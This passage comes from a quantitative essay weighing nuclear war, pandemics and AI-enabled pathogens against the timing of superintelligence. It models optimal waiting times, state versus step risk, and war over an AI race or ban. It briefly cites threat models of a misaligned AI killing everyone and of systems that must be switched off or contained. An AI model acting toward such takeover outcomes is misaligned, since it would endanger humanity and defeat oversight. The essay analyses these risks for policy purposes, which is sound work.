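Even without a severe winter, a US–Russian war would wreck much of the AI industry. Most leading American developers are headquartered in or near large cities. The 150-million-tonne scenario includes attacks on Germany and Japan, which supply the chip industry with mirrors and chemicals, but not on Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. Rural data centres might survive but lose their power and staff.

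The guess of 10–40 years for this case starts from the recovery after the Second World War. West Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output within about a decade, with help from an undamaged United States. After a nuclear war, there might be no undamaged country to help, and the survivors would have to rebuild one of the most complicated supply chains in history. They would probably restore farms, hospitals and power stations first.

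A severe winter would hit the leading AI countries hardest. With 150 million tonnes of soot, food supplies in both China and the United States would fall by about 99%. Australia might still feed its whole population, but it has no advanced chip industry. Worldwide, 1.0 to 1.4 billion people would survive, a population the world last had in the nineteenth century. Humanity took 150 to 230 years to get from that population to today's AI. The survivors might be faster because they would already know what was possible and how much of it worked, but they would start in a ruined world. The guess of 50–200 years allows for both their knowledge and the destruction.

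### A pandemic that kills half of humanity

If a pandemic killed half of humanity, about four billion people would survive, as many as were alive in the mid-1970s. They would inherit nearly all the world's equipment, including its chip factories and data centres, though these might need repairs if their staff had abandoned them.

Everyone in a small but essential group of specialists might die. Suppose that making an advanced chip involves 1,000 skills, and that each person has an even chance of survival. If only five people have each skill, the chance that all five die is about 3%, so the industry would lose about 31 skills and might stop until somebody relearned them. If twenty people have each skill, it would almost certainly lose none. In reality, deaths would be more clustered, because colleagues infect one another.

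*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* calls Covid a mild pandemic and suggests that a severe one could cause a depression and reduce investment in chip factories, delaying AGI by many years. But in the longer run, a shortage of workers might speed up AGI development by giving employers more reason to automate. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans, and their civilisation did not collapse. A delay of 5–20 years seems a reasonable estimate, though nobody has seen how a modern economy copes with such losses.

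### A pandemic that kills nearly everyone

If 99.9% of people died, about eight million would be left, scattered across the world. Even if 1,000 people had shared a skill, there would be about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) that none of them survived. Chip production would end, and existing chips would fail long before anyone could replace them. Most disks holding model weights would probably become unreadable within decades, but printed books could last for centuries, so later generations might know that AI had existed and roughly how it worked.

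The surviving population would also need to be large enough to support specialised industries. The next table shows how long it would take to reach one billion, about the world's population in 1800, at three steady growth rates. A billion is only a convenient marker, since nobody knows the smallest population that could make advanced chips.

| Survivors | Growth of 0.1% a year | Growth of 1% a year | Growth of 2% a year |
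|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million (99% die) | 2,500 years | 250 years | 130 years |
| 8 million (99.9% die) | 4,800 years | 490 years | 240 years |
| 800,000 (99.99% die) | 7,100 years | 720 years | 360 years |
| 300 | 15,000 years | 1,500 years | 760 years |

World population growth was 0.1% a year or less for most of history and peaked at about 2% in the 1960s. The delay therefore depends more on whether survivors keep modern medicine and farming than on how many people survive.

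### The case for recovery and the case against

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez thinks a collapse of civilisation is extremely unlikely to lead fairly directly to extinction if half of humanity dies and the infrastructure survives, and still fairly unlikely to do so if 99.99% die. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she argues that disasters usually spare some regions and that as few as 300 survivors might be enough to restore the population. That figure is closer to a minimum than to a safe number, because such a small group would have to stay together and avoid bad luck.

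People could survive a catastrophe without recovering their technology. Rodriguez did not estimate the chance that technology would stagnate permanently, and she describes her work as a first step. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord is fairly optimistic about recovery. He points out that people developed agriculture and cities independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that neither was a fluke. Survivors would also start with domesticated crops, metal in the ruins and libraries. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also considers recovery likely, even after a disaster that killed 99% of people.

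The best argument against recovery is that survivors might not be able to industrialise again. Farming began independently many times, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once and then spread, so we cannot tell from history how likely it was. It also depended on cheap coal, and people have burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. MacAskill gives this as a reason to leave some coal in the ground. Survivors could use charcoal, water power and scrap metal, but no whole society has industrialised that way.

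A civilisation that recovered could collapse again. If it had a 90% chance of recovering each time, its chance of recovering from seven collapses in a row would be 48%.

### Whether later generations would face the same choice

Survivors of a disaster could probably build superintelligence eventually. This is almost certain after a war over Taiwan, because the same companies would still exist, and very likely after a pandemic that killed half of humanity. It is much less certain after a disaster that killed nearly everyone, because no society has ever rebuilt an industrial economy from a few million people.

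The forecasts for nuclear war allow a rough estimate of how often a catastrophe would only postpone the decision about superintelligence. Experts' estimates implied that about one nuclear catastrophe in 15 would cause extinction or come very close to it, and superforecasters' estimates implied one in 54. If the survivors of the other catastrophes had a 5% chance of never recovering, which is a guess, 89–93% of nuclear catastrophes would only postpone the decision. If that chance were 30%, the range would fall to 65–69%.

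Later generations might blame technology for the catastrophe and ban AI, or they might want AI more because they were poor and short of workers. They could continue the old alignment research if it had survived, but otherwise they would have to start again.

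## Which would come first, and how the three futures affect one another

A nuclear war or a pandemic can prevent superintelligence only if it happens first. The chance of that depends on how often such disasters occur and how soon someone would otherwise build superintelligence.

### Disaster or superintelligence

Let h be the annual hazard of a disaster that stops AI development, and a the annual hazard that somebody builds superintelligence. Treat both as constant, and assume for now that neither affects the other. In any short period the two chances are in the ratio h to a, so when one of the events finally happens, the chance that it is the disaster is

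h / (h + a)

A median arrival time of 10 years converts to a hazard of 6.9% a year (ln 2 ÷ 10), and one of 25 years to 2.8%, by the same method used for the nuclear forecasts. The two-year median in the table represents the fastest current forecasts. The last column gives the chance of a disaster during a ban that lasts a century.

| Annual hazard of a disaster | Disaster first, 2-year median | Disaster first, 10-year median | Disaster first, 25-year median | Disaster within a century under a ban |
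|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.14% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 13% | 27% | 63% |

The middle row is close to published forecasts for disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, which total about 0.08–0.16% a year. The bottom row reflects a view far more pessimistic than the median expert's. If nine in ten such disasters only postpone superintelligence, the middle row's 1.4% chance falls to about 0.14% for a disaster that ends the effort for good.

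A constant hazard is a crude model of how a technology arrives. Under it, the chance of success each year stays the same for as long as superintelligence hasn't been built. Some waits are therefore very long, which raises the average to 14 years when the median is 10. If superintelligence were certain to arrive in exactly ten years, the disaster would come first 1.0% of the time instead of 1.4%, or 9.5% instead of 13% at the higher disaster hazard.

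A ban can also end without a disaster, if governments abandon or evade it. If the chance of such a collapse is 2% a year, close to the record of past treaties, a disaster would come first only 5% of the time if the annual risk of disaster is 0.1%, and 33% of the time if it is 1%. Even at the pessimistic 1%, a ban is more likely to collapse than to be ended by a disaster.

### State risk and step risk

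In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of danger. State risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, so it grows the longer that condition lasts. A world with nuclear weapons runs this risk every year. Step risk comes from passing through a transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and people face it once, however long they have waited. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, Bostrom considered the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of building it.

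In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) put rough numbers on this comparison. He used Toby Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics to calculate a state risk of about 0.003% a year. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would carry a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by one percentage point. By these figures, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. The one-point guess is very uncertain, but it would have to be about 300 times too high to reverse the result.

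Other dangerous technologies make the comparison closer. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers total about 8% over a century, similar to his 10% for AI. An early, safe superintelligence might protect people from all of these dangers. After a long delay, people would have faced them without its help and would still face the risk from AI. McAleese considers this the strongest argument for hurrying, though he notes that hurrying also leaves less time for alignment.

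His comparison of century-long totals makes the argument look stronger than it is. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.09% a year. By his figures, a year's delay would still remove about eleven times as much risk as it added.

AI itself can be a state risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that faces one hazard from running its current system and another from training a stronger one. The hazard from running the system grows with every month of use, while the hazard from training depends on how much capability increases, not on how fast it increases. Slowing down therefore adds months of exposure to existing systems without making each step up in capability safer. A slowdown reduces the total risk only if safety research in the extra months lowers the danger by more than the added exposure raises it.

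In Gan's main scenario, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These results are illustrations, because the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements. The risk from just running the AI rises from about 0.2% a month for the first system to about 45% a month for the last. A pause at the beginning therefore adds little risk, but a pause at the end could be disastrous unless the developer switches the system off or contains it. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's advice to pause late, because he wants researchers to spend the pause studying the advanced system.

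### How long to wait

State and step risk together give a rule for how long to wait. The aim here is to maximise humanity's chance of survival, whereas Bostrom's 2026 model maximises the life expectancy of people now alive. The rule needs three quantities:

- r is the risk of existential catastrophe if somebody launched a superintelligence today.
- k is the rate at which safety research lowers that risk.
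- h is now the annual hazard of an existential catastrophe from anything else.

Humanity survives t years of the other dangers with probability e^(−ht), and a launch at that point goes well with probability 1 − re^(−kt). The chance of surviving both is

S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − re^(−kt))

Another year of waiting helps as long as it lowers the launch risk by more than it adds from other causes. The gain is k × re^(−kt) and the loss is h × (1 − re^(−kt)). They are equal when the remaining launch risk, re^(−kt), has fallen to h/(k + h). Solving for t gives

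t = (1/k) × ln[r(k + h)/h]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not help.

With r at 20% and k at 10% a year, the best wait is about 30 years if h is 0.1% and about 8 years if h is 1%. The 30-year wait reduces the launch risk to 1% and gives a 96% overall chance of survival. The 8-year wait reduces the launch risk only to 9% and gives an 84% chance of survival. Launching at once would give an 80% chance in both cases. The table shows the best wait for other values.

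| Risk today and how fast it falls | Other dangers 0.01% a year | Other dangers 0.1% a year | Other dangers 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 1% a year | 301 years | 79 years | 0 years |
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 53 years | 30 years | 8 years |
| 20%, falling 30% a year | 21 years | 14 years | 6 years |
| 80%, falling 1% a year | 439 years | 217 years | 47 years |
| 80%, falling 10% a year | 67 years | 44 years | 22 years |
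| 80%, falling 30% a year | 26 years | 18 years | 11 years |

Published forecasts of extinction from other causes total about 0.001–0.02% a year, so they fit the 0.01% column best. The 0.1% column suits someone who thinks civilisation would rarely recover from a global catastrophe. The speed of safety research usually matters more than the starting risk. With other dangers at 0.1% a year, raising the starting risk from 20% to 80% adds 14 years to a 30-year wait, while cutting the rate of safety progress from 10% to 1% adds 49 years.

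A government might decide when to launch based on the risk to itself rather than to humanity. If it put the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year, it would be willing to launch once the risk from launching had fallen to 9%. For humanity as a whole, with h at 0.1%, the right threshold would be 1%. Better alignment methods could then backfire. If a new method cut the launch risk from 12% to 5%, the government would launch, although everyone else would be safer if it kept waiting.

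### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only survival, so it leaves out the people who die during the wait and the benefits they miss. It assumes that one decision-maker controls the launch, that nobody else builds a superintelligence in the meantime, that a successful launch ends all danger, and that safety research removes the same proportion of the risk each year.

Nobody knows that proportion. If someone waited 30 years expecting the launch risk to fall by 10% a year, but it fell by only 2% a year, the risk would still be 11%. Continuing to measure the risk and launching when it reached the h/(k + h) limit would therefore be better than fixing a date in advance, but current alignment tests cannot measure it.

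Gan shows how this uncertainty limits what a regulator can guarantee. In Gan's main scenario, the regulator wants to keep the total risk from all companies below about 5% a month and to delay progress by at most a year, so that a rival cannot catch up. No rule can guarantee both unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

Gan proposes putting all computing power into safety research first, then following the original development path a year late. Computing power keeps growing, so the postponed development would need only an eighth of the total by then, leaving the rest for more safety research. The plan would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but it needs safety research to be 69% as productive as assumed. Gan also leaves the rival's behaviour out of the model and assumes that the company obeys.

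### A war over the race

The disasters discussed so far are independent of AI, but the race to build superintelligence might also cause one. Amadori, who works for Miotti's group, ControlAI, expects that it would. In his July 2026 essay *The Three Filters*, he argues that almost every plan for surviving superintelligence fails by leading to war, to a misaligned AI that kills everyone, or to a permanent dictatorship by whoever controls the technology.

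Amadori argues that the race could lead to war because a state that believes its rival is about to gain total and permanent control has as much to fear as one about to lose all its cities. It would begin with spying and sabotage. If the rival had protected its project well, stopping it might require broader attacks, such as wrecking the electricity grid, supporting a coup or invading. He sees strong pressures towards escalation at each stage and no strong mechanism to prevent a nuclear war.

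This goes further than the usual theory of deterrence by sabotage, which treats strikes on data centres as the last resort. It also depends on governments behaving like single-minded players in a game. Real governments are divided, slow and often unwilling to take enormous risks, especially over a danger that many of their officials don't believe in. They also may not know how close a rival is, as the Soviet Union needed years of espionage to obtain American atomic secrets. A moderate lead in AI might also give far less military power than Amadori assumes, since whoever held the lead would still need factories, robots and weapons.

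These objections are good reasons to doubt that war is close to certain, but even a low probability would matter. In the earlier case with a median arrival of 10 years and a hazard of 0.1%, a disaster came first 1.4% of the time. If the final stage of the race carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the total would rise to about 11%. Nearly all of the danger would come from the race, though most such wars would postpone superintelligence rather than prevent it.

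### A war over the ban

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, rates four courses governments might take. "Lock-in" means a lasting, harmful political order, such as a worldwide dictatorship.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
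| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These judgements come from a group that favours a halt. Its low rating for the risk of war under a halt is questionable, because MIRI's later draft treaty permits air strikes that could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to prevent.

Amadori's remedy, international coordination, has the same weakness. A state that cheated successfully would gain everything he says the race offers, so states would still be tempted to cheat. One answer is that governments that understood the stakes would treat a secret project almost as a declaration of war, which would deter cheating. But treating it that way would also make false alarms more dangerous, because inspectors might mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret project, much as radar operators have mistaken a research rocket for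 a missile.

If the race carried a one-time 10% chance of war and a ban removed it, then by a rough calculation the ban would lower the overall chance of war over thirty years as long as enforcement added less than 0.35% a year (−ln 0.9 ÷ 30). Over a century, the limit would be about 0.1% a year, close to the experts' median for a nuclear catastrophe from all causes. One serious accusation every five years, each with a 1% chance of causing a war, would add 0.2% a year, which is within the limit for a thirty-year delay but above the limit for a hundred-year ban.

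The comparison is less favourable to a delay that ends in another race, because the world would have run the risks of enforcement for decades and would still face the 10%. A delay reduces the danger of war most if governments also agree on who will build superintelligence afterwards and how they will share control of it.

War also affects AI risk after the fighting stops. McAleese points out that a conflict between great powers that fell well short of ending civilisation could make cooperation on AI much harder and encourage governments to develop it recklessly. Such a war could therefore do most of its lasting harm by making the later launch of a superintelligence more dangerous.

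### Pathogens made with AI

AI could increase the danger of pandemics well before anyone builds superintelligence. The biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 thought that AI at certain levels of performance would raise the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic fivefold. MIRI's team warns that developers are likely to release highly capable models openly. It also doubts that defences could keep up, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against.

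This affects when a halt should begin. A halt keeps the best models at roughly the capability they have that day, and people live with those models for as long as it lasts. Suppose the risk from other dangers were 0.1% a year under a halt at today's level and 0.5% a year under a later one. Halting later would then shorten the best wait from 30 years to 14 and lower the overall chance of survival from 96% to about 89%. An early halt would allow more time at less risk, although models that people have already downloaded would stay in use either way.

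The same experts thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. These safeguards don't require a halt, but a halt would give governments time to introduce them before models improved further.

### Whether safe AI and growth would reduce other dangers

A permanent ban would leave humanity to manage the other dangers without superintelligence. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe stayed constant, however small, a catastrophe would eventually become almost certain.

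*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a general case for faster technological progress. In its simplest model, the risk of catastrophe at any given time depends only on how advanced technology is. A civilisation that stops progressing faces the same risk for ever, so catastrophe is inevitable, while one that progresses faster spends less time at each dangerous level. The paper adds that the risk may rise at first and later fall, because as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they become willing to give up more of it for safety.

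The effect can be modest. In one of their examples, where the hazard is 0.1% a year and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival, jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In the waiting model, by comparison, ten years of safety research would cut the launch risk from 20% to 7%, a drop of almost 13 points.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model covers technology as a whole, while a ban on superintelligence would stop only one part of it. Vaccines, disease monitoring and safeguards against accidental nuclear war could all continue to improve. If these improvements halved a 0.1% annual hazard every fifty years, the total risk over all future time would be about 7%, or about 51% if the hazard started at 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down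 all research. Bostrom calls this approach differential technological development.

The case for speed is weaker still for step risks. If doubling the pace of research doubles the annual danger, the total danger stays the same, because the research takes half as long. If doubling the pace quadruples the annual danger, the total doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed could raise or lower the total danger. A race in which developers skip precautions looks more like the case where speed raises it.

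In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high if dangerous technology already exists. This is a good argument against stopping all progress, but a much weaker one against delaying a single technology with an unusually large step risk.

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work. According to a forum post titled *Summary*, he objects that the model ties danger to consumption, although the worst dangers probably come from new technology, so people could give up a great deal of consumption without becoming much safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model answers this criticism, but it still assumes that governments choose the best safety policy for their level of wealth. They acknowledge that bad enough policy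 could reverse the result.

Superintelligence might not remove the other dangers, either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a world in which AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that economic growth is increasing existential risk, so nobody takes the necessary precautions. The waiting formula can account for this if h includes only the danger that superintelligence would remove. If superintelligence removed half of a 0.1% hazard, the best wait would rise from 30 years to 37. If it increased the other dangers, they would not be a reason to hurry.

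### How much the links change the best wait

The next table starts from a launch risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, and a risk of 0.1% a year from other dangers. It then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 30 years |
| Building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of war, whenever it happens | 30 years |
| Enforcing the halt adds 0.2% a year to the other dangers | 19 years |
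| Existing AI raises the other dangers fivefold | 14 years |
| Superintelligence would remove only half of the other dangers | 37 years |
| The halt has a 2% chance each year of collapsing into a race that doubles the remaining launch risk | 28 years |

The chance of war in the second row does not change the best plan because waiting does not reduce it. The collapse in the last row changes the best plan only a little, but the halt would have only about a 57% chance of lasting the full 28 years.

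In every row of the table, waiting at least a decade is better than launching immediately. At these values of r and k, an immediate launch would be safest only if the other dangers reached 2.5% a year, more than a hundred times the highest total of the published extinction forecasts. If safety research lowered the launch risk by only 1% a year, other dangers of 0.25% a year would be enough. A halt that brought safety research almost to a standstill would therefore weaken the case for waiting more than any of the changes in the table.
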